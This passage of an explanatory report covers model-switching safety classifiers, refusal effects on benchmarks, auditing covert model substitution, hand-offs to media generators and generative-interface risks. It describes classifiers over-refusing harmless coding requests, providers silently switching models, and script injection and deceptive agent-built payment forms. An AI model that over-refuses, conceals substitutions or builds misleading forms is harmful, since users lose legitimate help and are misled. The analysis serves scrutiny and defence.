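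Cybersecurity safeguards became stricter for a while. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and brought it back in July with a new classifier, which the company acknowledged would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the newest version, Fable 5.2, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in the company's early tests. Le Goff adds that in an independent evaluation, a request for a plan to protect an application against attack still triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

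### What a benchmark score then measures

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first counting Opus 4.8's answers to blocked questions as part of the result, then counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method, which ranked it second among all models, and 55.56% by the second, which ranked it 94th.

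If both scores come from the same run, the 37.62-point gap between them is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly. Opus therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the 93.18% score. Fable answered at most 62.38% of the questions and got 55.56% of the whole set right, so at least 89% of its answers were correct.

| Treatment of blocked questions | GPQA Diamond | What the score describes |
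|---|---|---|
| Opus's answers count | 93.18% | The service in Anthropic's apps, or through the API with a fallback |
| Refusals count as failures | 55.56% | The API without a fallback |
| Left out | At least 89% (calculated) | Fable, on the questions that the classifier let through |

With the third method, the classifier determines which questions remain, so for a fair comparison other models need to be scored on the same subset. Agents' Last Exam does this. On tasks that Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. Across all tasks, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

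The drop to 17.6% probably reflects the change of model rather than harder tasks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher over all tasks than on the ones Fable handled alone, so it apparently did no worse on the diverted ones. The published numbers aren't quite consistent, however. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus, the two pass rates would average 21.0%, so the team may have counted refused and diverted tasks differently.

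Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a log and not in the answer, so separating the models took some effort. A score measured with the classifiers in place can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The August update alone would probably have raised Fable's GPQA Diamond score under the stricter method. According to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic attributes any remaining gap between Fable and Mythos scores to tasks that trigger the safeguards, but outsiders could not test Mythos 5 to check this.

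### Is switching better than refusing?

Dangerous requests are so rare that even a fairly good classifier flags mostly harmless ones, which is the argument for switching models. For example, if 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

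Refusing would leave all 9,999 of those users without an answer. Switching gives them an answer from a model that was the best Claude available to the public a few months earlier. The 99 dangerous requests also reach that model, which is acceptable only if it cannot help much with them. At launch, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Switching also let Anthropic be cautious in biology without holding the new model back from programmers and lawyers.

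If the classifier misses a dangerous request, that request goes to Fable at full strength, so fallback protects users only as well as the classifier works. Anthropic reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That finding is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous requests.

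A fallback model must also stay weak in the restricted subject, which gets harder as a company improves all its models. Opus 5 needed no biology fallback, but Opus 5.5 was better at biology, so Anthropic gave it one. The company now has to maintain an older model for each restricted subject or find another way to handle flagged requests.

These errors affect some users more than others. A virologist loses the strongest model for most of the working day, while a novelist may never see the notice. Anthropic's verification programs loosen the safeguards for security professionals and life-science organizations, which helps a pharmaceutical company more than a student. Errors can also cost developers money, because they can pay for a mistakenly blocked request and then for Opus's answer. At launch Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any output, but by September 2026 it charged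 for them in biology and two other categories, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

Instead of switching to a second model, a developer can train one model to answer risky questions safely. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits when a question is dual-use, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. A student who asks this gets a useful general answer. But the model that holds the dangerous knowledge also has to limit how much of it to share, whereas a weaker model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks.

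For requests about biology and cyberattacks, switching seems better than refusing, provided that the fallback model is less capable and the user can see the change. The case for switching is weaker for emotional conversations, since OpenAI's results suggest that the company could train the default model to respond about as well as the model that takes over.

### Can outsiders tell which model answered?

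Anthropic's labels give users much more information than ChatGPT did in September 2025. Disclosure can also be unobtrusive. A month earlier, ChatGPT had shown the model's name to anyone who hovered over the "Regenerate" button, The Decoder reported. But a label is still the company's own statement. A chatbot's answer about which model is active also depends on the company, because a language model can identify itself only from its training or from instructions the company supplies.

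*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out what an independent check would have to establish. A provider advertises a certain model, which gives each possible answer y to a request x with probability P(y | x). The service that the customer actually reaches has its own probabilities, Q(y | x). The provider is honest if

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every request x

and has substituted another model if the two differ for some requests. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained version or a different model altogether. A useful audit must rarely accuse an honest provider and rarely miss a substitution.

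An auditor can check a service that runs an openly available model, such as Llama, by running a trusted copy and comparing its answers with the service's. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a trusted copy of Fable or GPT-6, so outside auditors can't make this comparison for those models.

A safety switch is also harder to detect than a wholesale substitution because it affects few requests. If a provider secretly switched 1% of ordinary requests, an auditor who sent 100 random requests would have a 37% chance of seeing no switched answers (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even if one request were switched, the auditor would see only one odd answer, which could be normal variation. Auditors have a better chance if they focus on subjects likely to trigger a switch, but they have to guess which subjects those are.

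*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) takes the position of an ordinary customer, who sees only the chat interface and not the provider's logs. Audits based on the content or style of answers are not very robust against realistic substitutions, so the paper looks for evidence in the reasoning summaries that some chatbots display. However, those summaries also come from the provider's software, and there are none to examine when a fast model answers without displaying its reasoning.

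Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed switch, as ChatGPT users did when an unfamiliar model name appeared in conversation data. But they cannot show that no switch took place without access to the company's records of which model handled each request.

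## Passing requests to image, video and audio generators

When Claude switches from Fable to Opus, Opus receives the same conversation that Fable did. A media generator usually receives only a few lines of instruction and perhaps some pictures. The orchestrator writes those lines, so any detail it leaves out is unlikely to appear in the poster, clip or song.

### How the hand-off works

OpenAI documents the following steps for developers who add its image generator to a conversation.

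1. The language model decides whether the request needs a picture. Words such as "draw" or "edit" help, and a developer can also force the call.
2. The model gathers what the picture depends on, including uploaded images and earlier results.
3. It rewrites the request as an instruction for the generator.
4. It chooses the size, quality and background, unless the developer has fixed them, and decides whether to make a new picture or edit an existing one.
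5. The generator receives the instruction and any input pictures. While it works, it can send back up to three unfinished versions.
6. The finished picture arrives as a long string of characters, which the application converts into an image file and displays.

xAI describes much the same arrangement for its own language models, which can also generate a picture and then edit it within one request.

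Step 3 can change the meaning of a request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which could mean that either animal is wearing the scarf. The language model's rewrite puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. The rewrite doesn't show the generator that the original was ambiguous, and a user who had pictured the cat in the scarf would probably blame the generator. Developers can read the rewritten instruction in a field called `revised_prompt`.

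A developer who has the right wording can avoid this by calling the generator directly. OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends direct calls for a single picture from a single prompt, and the conversational route for pictures that a user will keep refining.

### The ferry poster

Suppose the assistant has found boats from Oban to Craignure at 07:30, 12:15 and 18:40 every day in the week of 30 November, except that the company has cancelled Wednesday's 18:40. The user wrote only "find this week's ferry times, make a poster of them and add a short jingle". The orchestrator might send the image generator this instruction (the times and wording are invented):

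```json
{
  "prompt": "A travel poster titled \"Ferries from Oban\". Below the title, in large clear lettering: \"30 November to 6 December. Daily 07:30, 12:15, 18:40\". A white ferry passes a lighthouse at sunset. Navy and cream, 1930s style. No other text.",
  "size": "1024x1536",
  "quality": "high",
  "action": "generate"
}
```

| Detail | In the conversation | In the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
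| Lighthouse, sunset, 1930s style | Not mentioned | Included | Added |
| Destination | Craignure | Missing | Dropped |
| Wednesday's 18:40 | Cancelled | Covered by "Daily" | Distorted |

The poster would send people to the quay on Wednesday evening for a boat that isn't running, even if the generator drew every letter perfectly. The instruction is still good by the usual standards, because it puts the exact wording in quotation marks and rules out extra text, as OpenAI advises.

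Listing each day separately would fix Wednesday but increase the number of clock times on the poster from three (12 digits) to 20 (80 digits). If the generator drew each digit correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, all the times would be right on 98.8% of the short posters and 92.3% of the full ones. The full version is still better because the short one is always wrong about Wednesday, but someone has to check the finished picture.

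The generator can also add details that weren't in the instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a sample slide of market figures and tells developers to check any percentage the model adds. Checking a poster therefore means comparing the instruction with the ferry company's page, and then the picture with the instruction.

### Native and delegated generation

ChatGPT has used both native generation, in which the model that holds the conversation produces the picture itself, and delegated generation, in which that model passes an instruction to another model.

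In 2023 ChatGPT sent image requests to DALL-E 3. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rewrote the prompt in every DALL-E 3 request, and developers could not turn this off. The same request could produce different prompts because a language model's output varies from run to run, and the image generator added further variation.

GPT-4o's image generation, which reached ChatGPT in March 2025, was native, meaning the model produced images itself rather than writing a prompt for a separate generator. In principle, every earlier message and uploaded picture could influence the result. If a user had mentioned a Wednesday cancellation before asking for a poster, that detail would still be in the context window while the model drew the poster. The model might ignore the detail, but it would not have to rely on a summary to include it.

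The distinction soon became less clear, when OpenAI began offering developers gpt-image-1, which VentureBeat described as a variant of GPT-4o's native image generator. When a developer used it as a tool, a language model rewrote the request and gpt-image-1 drew the picture, much as with DALL-E 3. OpenAI shut gpt-image-1 down on 23 October 2026, but developers can use its successors in the same way. "Native" therefore describes how a company built a generator, and a product may still send that generator only a short instruction.

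Google's image models are also closely related to its chatbot. Nano Banana 2 Lite runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*. In *Let's go Bananas with GenMedia* (2026), Vernade, who helps outside developers use Google's models, says the long-term ambition is one model for everything, but gives a practical reason for separate releases, which is that an improvement to one capability is less likely to break another.

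### Planning before drawing

OpenAI released three versions of ChatGPT Images in 2026.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 21 April | A thinking mode with reasoning and web search |
| Images 2.5 | 8 September | More precise edits, sketches as input, up to 50% less waiting |
| Images 2.6 | 4 November | Animated GIFs, stored reference images and a planning setting for developers |

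In thinking mode, Images 2.0 can research a subject before it draws. It can also produce up to eight consistent images from one prompt, though The Decoder reported that only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got these extended results. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports OpenAI's claim that the system can verify its own output. Such a check might catch a misdrawn digit on the ferry poster, but it would catch the Wednesday error only if the system compared the poster with the original timetable.

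OpenAI has not fully explained where the planning happens. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) credits "our reasoning stack" with turning a basic prompt into a researched image, which suggests that a language model plans and the image model then generates the image. But with Images 2.6, developers can set how much the image model plans even when they call it directly. This planning could happen inside the image model or in a language model behind the same interface.

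OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contains one clue to how the image models work. To test their knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI asked them to draw pictures containing their working and a final answer, then graded the answer. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high capability in those subjects, but the test makes sense only if an image model can attempt a written question. The card describes the training data in general terms, but neither it nor the Images 2.0 card gives an architecture.

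Images 2.6 also provides no summary of its reasoning, so if a poster comes out wrong, a developer can see the rewritten instruction and the picture but not the plan that came between them.

OpenAI's clearest numbers on the thinking mode come from a safety test, for which it wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

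| Mode | Images generated | Images that broke the rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3,112 | 685 | 22.0% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 6.7% |

The thinking mode has more images because it produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again. Both rates are for the images before filtering, which the section on media safeguards covers.

OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so the result isn't evidence that planning alone makes images safer. The test shows that the system can replace part of a user's request before drawing anything, which is useful when the request is harmful. It doesn't measure how often the system also changes harmless requests, such as one for a medical illustration, or whether planning makes ordinary pictures more accurate.

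OpenAI's guide compares picture quality using three images of a football team made of cut paper. The larger Images 2.6 model drew them at low, medium and high levels of planning, which developers set with a parameter called `complexity`. In the low and medium versions, a large banner hung in front of the players. In the high version, the banner was in the stands, which left the foreground clear. The high version sounds better composed, but with one image per level, the difference could be chance. OpenAI also says that more planning may change little when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style, as the ferry instruction mostly does.

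### Google's generators and the end of Sora

Google has the wider range of generators, as Google Cloud's *Generative media models* and the company's app announcements show.

| Medium | Generators | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana 2 Lite | Pro is for detailed graphics and accurate text; Lite makes an image in about four seconds |
| Video | Veo 3.1, in three price tiers | Clips of 4, 6 or 8 seconds with sound, up to 4K resolution |
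| Video | Gemini Omni Flash | Clips with sound, up to 15 seconds in version 1.2; also edits existing video |
| Music | Lyria 3 and 3.5 | Songs or instrumental tracks, from text or pictures |
| Speech | Gemini Audio | Spoken narration and live conversation |

The Gemini app generates video with Gemini Omni, while Google Cloud still offers another video generator, Veo, to businesses. A developer and a Gemini user who type the same request can therefore get different video models.

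In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, which stayed available until 26 April. ChatGPT Images 2.6 can still animate a picture, but only as a GIF, a short, silent loop. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests using animated storyboards to test a character's movements before generating a complete video. The user would then have to make that video with another product.

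### A song with a cover

In February 2026, *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026) announced that the Gemini app could make 30-second songs with cover art. The user describes a song or uploads a photograph. The system writes the lyrics if the user hasn't supplied any, Lyria 3 produces the track, and Nano Banana draws the cover.

Google's announcement doesn't specify what Nano Banana receives. Vernade describes one way for developers to build such a chain, in which a program requests both text and audio from Lyria. The lyrics arrive first, so the program can start on the cover while Lyria is still generating the music. The image model then receives the lyrics but not the recording. A cover for the ferry jingle could show the right harbour, because the lyrics name it, but its mood would match the accordion only if the instruction described the music.

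### A picture that becomes a video

A video generator can also start from a finished picture. The developer sends an image made with Nano Banana to Gemini Omni Flash, which uses it as the first frame and generates the rest of the video. The video generator takes the character's face, the colours and the layout directly from the image instead of from a written description.

Making images before video also saves money. At the mid-2026 prices in the DeepLearning.AI article, a Nano Banana 2 Lite image cost 3.4 cents and a second of Omni Flash video cost 10 cents. A user who made ten images and turned the best one into a ten-second clip would pay $1.34. Making ten such clips instead would cost $10. But any mistake in the chosen image carries over into the video, so the user should check the image first.

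A starting picture doesn't specify what should happen next in a video. Vernade had this problem when he illustrated *The Wind in the Willows* with Google's models. Gemini wrote a prompt for a scene in which Rat rescues Mole in a snowy wood, and Nano Banana drew it. Vernade then sent the picture and the same prompt to Veo 3.1, which returned a clip in which the wrong character spoke.

For the second attempt, he showed Gemini the picture and asked for a new prompt describing the next few seconds. In that prompt, Rat lowers his pistols and reassures Mole, who breathes out in relief before they walk away together. Veo started from the same frame, and Vernade judged the result better, although neither character spoke. This is weak evidence for prompt rewriting, because he compared only two clips and was the only judge. The explanation for the first failure is still convincing, because a description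 of a still scene contains no instruction about who speaks.

Vernade also suggests why prompts written by a language model work well. He says that Gemini wrote a substantial share of the prompts in the training data for Google's media generators. If so, a rewritten request resembles the generator's training prompts more closely than a user's one-line message does.

### Editing the same picture several times

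Users rarely get the picture they want on the first try. To edit a picture, the orchestrator sends it back to the generator with a new instruction. OpenAI's software can find the picture from an identifier for the previous response or for the image itself, so the user can type "make it look realistic" without uploading the picture.

Each edit can also alter something the user wanted to keep. If the user asks for snow on the ferry poster, the generator might also change 18:40 to 18:10. OpenAI advises developers to change one thing at a time and repeat what must stay the same. If part of a picture must stay identical pixel for pixel, the company recommends using other software to copy the approved change into the original image. For the poster, that would mean copying the snowy background into the original and keeping its lettering.

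OpenAI claims in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the model follows instructions more reliably over several edits and preserves more of the original. It illustrates this with sample images but gives no error rate. Omni Flash can edit a clip up to three times, with each edit revising the previous version.

When a user points at part of a picture, the orchestrator has less to interpret. In ChatGPT, a user can click on an object and attach a comment such as "change this to blue", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*. ChatGPT also saves every version separately, so a bad edit doesn't overwrite the earlier picture.

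### Keeping a character the same

A generator that receives only the words "a rat in a blue jacket" may draw a different rat each time, because the description fits thousands of them. A reference image supplies most of the details that the words leave out.

Vernade tried two ways of giving an image model reference portraits for his book. First he generated all the pictures in one long conversation, so that the earlier portraits were available to the model. Then he had Gemini list the characters in each chapter, and a program looked up their saved portraits and sent the model only those. The results looked broadly similar. With the second method, the developer knows exactly which pictures the generator received, and the program stops with an error if a portrait is missing.

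References preserve a character's appearance better than the meaning of a scene. In one of the snowy scenes, the prompt described a rescue, but Rat, though he looked right, seemed to be attacking Mole.

Since November, ChatGPT has been able to keep reference images, so users don't have to upload them for every new picture. When there are several references, the instruction also has to specify what each one is for. OpenAI advises numbering them and giving each a role, such as the subject, the clothing or the background. If the orchestrator mixes up two numbers, the generator may take the person from the image meant to supply the clothing.

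### Three designs for speech

Voice conversation raises the same problem as pictures, because turning sound into text discards information. In the original ChatGPT Voice, a chain of three models, the speech recognizer passed on the user's words but not their tone of voice.

A chain like this can restore some tone, but only if the text describes it. For his book, Vernade had Gemini rewrite a passage as a play, with directions such as whispering or stuttering, and then had a speech model read it aloud. The model used only two voices, one for the narrator and one for everybody else, but he could still tell the characters apart. However, they all spoke slowly, and the accent he had requested was missing.

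Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with one model that takes in and produces sound. It was faster, but it still worked in turns. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it used silence to detect when the user had finished, so it could start answering when someone had only paused to remember a name.

GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. It chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It can keep talking while a stronger language model searches or works through a harder question.

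| Design | Delay | Tone of voice | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models in sequence | Seconds, on average | Lost before the language model answers | The exact text that the language model received |
| One model, taking turns | About a third of a second for GPT-4o, after the user stops | Available to the model | Made separately from the answer |
| GPT-Live | No need to wait for a turn to end | Available to the voice model | Supplied alongside the sound |

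OpenAI reports in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than its GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. Speak, a customer that makes a language tutor, found almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI selected both figures for a product launch, but they are consistent with the design, since a model that listens continuously should be less likely to treat a pause as the end of a sentence.

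Delegation may again lose some of what a caller's voice conveys. In OpenAI's sample program for developers, the application passes the conversation to the second model as text and asks for two short sentences to read out. If ChatGPT works the same way, the model that researches the answer may receive only the words, even when GPT-Live can detect fear in the caller's voice. Delegated work also reflects the safety training of the model that does it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), so the safeguards can change when GPT-Live delegates.

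The one real advantage of the three-model chain is that its transcript is the language model's input. If a user asks about Tuesday's ferry and the recognizer writes "Thursday", a reviewer can see the mistake and where it happened. GPT-Live-1 also gives developers a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its replies. But the model responds to the audio, not the transcript, so the transcript could correctly show "Tuesday" even if the model answered about Thursday. A reviewer would then need the recording to find the error.

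## Answers built as interactive programs

An assistant can also answer the ferry request with a small interactive program, such as a timetable with a menu for the day and a box for the number of passengers. Unlike a poster or a clip, which is finished by the time the user sees it, the timetable responds to the user's choices. It runs on the user's phone or computer, whereas the model-written code in the earlier examples ran out of sight in a sandbox.

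Researchers call this *generative UI* (user interface) because the model produces buttons, menus and charts as well as words. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) connects generative UI to much older software that built screens for different devices from an abstract description of a task. The first chatbot examples were Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas, which put a document, code or a small application in a panel beside the conversation.

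### How Google's system writes a page

Google announced its version on 18 November 2025. According to the announcement, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), it launched in the Gemini app as an experiment called dynamic view, and in Google Search's AI Mode for paying subscribers in the United States. It ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The accompanying paper, also titled *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), includes the instructions and repair steps of an early prototype, so the live product may differ from what follows.

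1. The system gives the model the user's prompt, about 3,000 words of standing instructions, the date and, if the user shares it, a location.
2. The model plans an application and searches Google for the facts it needs. The instructions make searching mandatory for any named person, place or event. The model then lists about a dozen possible features and drops the weak ones.
3. The model writes one complete web page, with HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour.
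4. A set of small programs called post-processors repairs common faults in the page.
5. The user's browser displays the page and requests its pictures from Google's server.

The pictures work differently from those in an ordinary chat. The model doesn't wait for an image file. It writes an address into the page, and the server produces or finds the picture when the browser opens that address. A ferry page might contain these two lines:

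```html
<img src="/gen?prompt=white+ferry+passing+a+lighthouse&aspect=16:9" alt="A ferry">
<img src="/image?query=Craignure+ferry+terminal" alt="Craignure terminal">
```

The first line tells an image generator to draw a new picture, and the second runs an image search. Sending the results straight to the browser is efficient, but the model writes the page before the pictures are available. If the search returns a photograph of another pier, the page still labels it "Craignure terminal".

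As in a chat, the image generator receives only the text of each prompt, so the instructions tell the model to repeat a character's full description in every prompt. They also tell it to keep long text out of generated pictures.

The prototype had nine post-processors. One replaced placeholders with the real access keys for services such as Google Maps. Another added code that reports errors from the user's browser. Most of the rest fixed broken JavaScript, faulty styling, or icons that the model had made up.

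The instructions strongly encourage interactive answers. Even for "What's the time in Tel Aviv?", they call for a clock application instead of a line of text, which seems excessive for someone who only wants to know the time.

### What Google's evaluation measured

Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also wrote 100 prompts that ask for information, such as "history of tea". For each prompt, they compared their system's page with four alternatives: a website by a human expert, the top Google Search result, plain text from a language model, and the usual chatbot answer in markdown (text with simple headings, lists and tables). Two raters compared each pair and chose one side or "neutral".

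| Alternative | LMArena: preferred generative UI | LMArena: preferred the alternative | Information prompts: preferred generative UI | Information prompts: preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's website | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Markdown answer | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |

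The lead over markdown is far too large to be due to chance, even with fewer than 200 judgements per comparison on the LMArena prompts. The paper's other main claim is that the pages are at least comparable to expert work in 50% of cases, but this figure counts neutral votes as successes. The same calculation gives 44.5% on the information prompts.

The experts were freelance web designers who spent three to five hours on a page for $100 to $130. They could use AI tools, but they couldn't ask what an ambiguous prompt meant. A company's design team working for weeks would presumably make better pages.

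More importantly, Leviathan and colleagues showed raters finished pages and left generation time out of the comparison. The system often takes a minute or two to generate a page, or about half that if the user starts when it is only partly loaded. Someone standing on the quay at Oban may well prefer three lines of text now. The study shows which finished answer people liked, but not which one they would choose in use.

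The raters said which answer they preferred and did not score accuracy, so a page with an animated timeline could beat a plain list of correct dates even if the page's dates were wrong. In its announcement, Google acknowledges occasional inaccuracies but does not say how often they occur.

The paper counts "output errors", which fell sharply with better models. On the LMArena prompts, 60% of pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% from Gemini 2.0 Flash had one, but none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 did. The measure seems to cover only technical faults, so a page that loads properly but adds up fares wrongly would probably pass.

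The choice of model also mattered much more than the long instructions. The paper reports Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Gemini 3 scored 1706.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1332.9, so by this formula raters would prefer Gemini 3's page about 90% of the time. The full instructions scored 1553 and a minimal version scored 1496, so raters would prefer the page made with the full instructions about 58% of the time.

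### From free code to a fixed list of parts

A company can give the model less freedom than Google did here. The main options differ in what they let the model send to the user's device.

| What the model sends | Example | What it permits | What still has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any HTML and JavaScript | Google's generative UI | Almost anything a web page can do | The model's code, and any text it copied into the page |
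| An arrangement of ready-made components | ChatGPT's Intelligent UI | Charts, forms, maps and small tools in a familiar style | The model's choice of parts, its numbers and any logic it adds |
| A description in data, with no executable code | Google's A2UI | Whatever parts the receiving application offers | The labels, the values and what each button triggers |

OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) quotes the company's description of its two parts. The first is a library of components that gives every answer a similar look, and the model decides how to combine them. The second is a compiler that turns the model's output into a working display piece by piece, so the user sees the top of the answer while the model is still writing the rest. This reduces the wait for an answer,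 which Google's raters never experienced.

GPT-6 can also answer in plain text when that is enough. kv.by's *OpenAI представила обновление Intelligent UI для ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's designers worked out where charts and buttons help and where they clutter the screen. Users can turn off "Layout and visuals" on the web, although Search Engine Journal notes that some visual elements may still appear. The Pro thinking level, the strongest option in the chat, doesn't support Intelligent UI.

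It isn't clear how much code the model writes. Engadget reported that ChatGPT can build a playable version of the game Snake. A library of buttons and charts would not normally contain the rules of Snake, so the model presumably writes some of the logic itself. The design's safety depends on where that logic runs and what it can access, which neither Engadget nor ETV Bharat explains.

A2UI is an open format from Google that lets a program called an agent, possibly run by another company, describe an interface without sending any code to the application that will display it. According to Google's *Introducing A2UI*, the application keeps a catalog of approved components, such as a card, a button or a text field, and the agent can request only these. The application then draws them with its own parts and in its own style.

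A simplified description of a ferry booking form might look like this (real A2UI messages use different field names):

```json
{
  "components": [
    {"id": "form", "type": "Card", "children": ["title", "time", "book"]},
    {"id": "title", "type": "Text", "text": "Oban to Craignure, Wednesday"},
    {"id": "time", "type": "ChoicePicker", "options": "sailings"},
    {"id": "book", "type": "Button", "label": "Reserve", "action": "reserve"}
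  ],
  "data": {"sailings": ["07:30", "12:15"]}
}
```

The A2UI project puts components in a flat list, where they refer to one another by name, because a language model can easily write such a list one item at a time. The values are kept separate from the layout, so if the company reinstates the 18:40, the agent can send the new time without describing the form again. Google's page-writing prototype has to produce the whole page again after every follow-up request, so the model could miscopy a departure even when the user asks only for larger letters.

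Describing an interface as data limits its flexibility. Data can't calculate anything, so a slider that updates a total needs either a component that the application's developers wrote or another message to the agent. InfoQ (2026) cites a Reddit post predicting that every interface will end up looking the same. It also quotes a critic who expects security bugs and impersonation even with A2UI. As a compromise, software architect Brian Love suggested keeping the catalog fixed but letting the model add dynamic overlays. The application would fall back to a predictable display whenever a description failed its checks.

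### Script injection

Letting a model write arbitrary HTML creates a risk of *cross-site scripting*, in which a browser runs someone else's code as part of a page the user trusts. Suppose someone posts a comment containing JavaScript on the ferry company's website. If the model copies that comment into its own page as live code, the user's browser runs it, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any system.

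The harm this does depends on what the page can access. According to The Decoder, developers commonly run such pages in a sandbox or an *iframe*, a page within a page that the browser can isolate from its surroundings. The instructions for Google's prototype forbid the model to write code that accesses the surrounding page or stores data in the browser. This prevents accidents by the model, but only the browser's own restrictions would stop code that came from a comment section.

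In programmatic tool calling, the developer's application can keep an access key away from the program. But when a post-processor writes a key into a page, the key goes to the user's device, where anyone can read it, so the company has to limit what the key allows.

Google Cloud emphasizes cross-site scripting in its case for A2UI, and the reasoning holds because an application that never runs the agent's code can't run malicious code from it. But the argument rests on A2UI's design, not on measurements of how often model-written pages have harmed anyone.

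### Misleading buttons and forms

A catalog controls which parts appear, but not whether their labels match what they do. In the booking form above, the "Reserve" button could hold a seat for ten minutes or buy a non-refundable ticket. The description would be valid either way, and the user would see the same button.

Native styling may make deception easier. It makes an agent's form look like part of the application, which Google presents as an advantage. But a dishonest third party's agent could then ask for a card number in the colours and lettering of an application the user already trusts. A chatbot can also ask for one in plain text, but people are used to typing card numbers into forms.

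The application can reduce this risk because it controls what it displays. It could label forms from outside agents, block password fields in them, or show its own confirmation with the price before any purchase. These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work with real users.

### Calculators that compute the wrong thing

kv.by describes a calculator that ChatGPT built for renting in San Francisco. The user moves sliders for income and expenses, and the tool shows what share of after-tax income the rent on each flat would take. Assumptions are harder to see in a calculator than in a paragraph.

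The result depends on how the program estimates tax. For example, a tenant might earn $120,000 a year and pay $3,000 a month in rent. If the program uses a tax rate of 25%, the tenant's take-home pay is $7,500 a month and rent takes 40% of it. If the true rate is 33%, take-home pay is $6,700 and rent takes about 45%. A tenant who had decided to spend no more than 40% would wrongly conclude that they could afford the flat.

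A written answer might well have included the 25%, and the user could have objected. In a calculator, that number can sit in code the user never sees. The sliders make the problem worse because the same mistake produces a different wrong answer at every setting, while the controls make the calculator look tested. kv.by doesn't report any error in the real calculator; the example only shows how one could stay hidden.

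None of the three designs prevents this. Even a trusted component will display a wrong percentage if it is given one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot’s interactive outputs* reports that OpenAI evaluated interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness during training. A calculator could do well on all three while using the wrong tax rate. OpenAI may test the arithmetic separately. A useful figure to publish would be the share of generated calculators that give correct results across their whole range of inputs.

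Developers can catch some of these mistakes by showing the formula and assumptions next to the result. For common calculations such as loan repayments, they can also write and test the component themselves, so the model supplies only the inputs.

### Sources that disappear into a chart

A citation marker that is harmless in prose can stop a program from running. One of the nine post-processors in Google's prototype removes citations that the model has wrongly placed in JavaScript. This keeps the page working, but if the citation supported a number in a chart, the reader may lose the only link to its source. Leviathan and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

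The prototype's instructions require search results to support every factual claim on the page. A reader can't check that requirement without the links.

Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 doesn't explain how sources will appear when an answer takes the form of a chart, comparison or tool. ChatGPT's help page mentions a "Sources" button, where available, for answers that use web search. If a chart combined ferry fares from five companies, a single list of links wouldn't show which page each fare came from.

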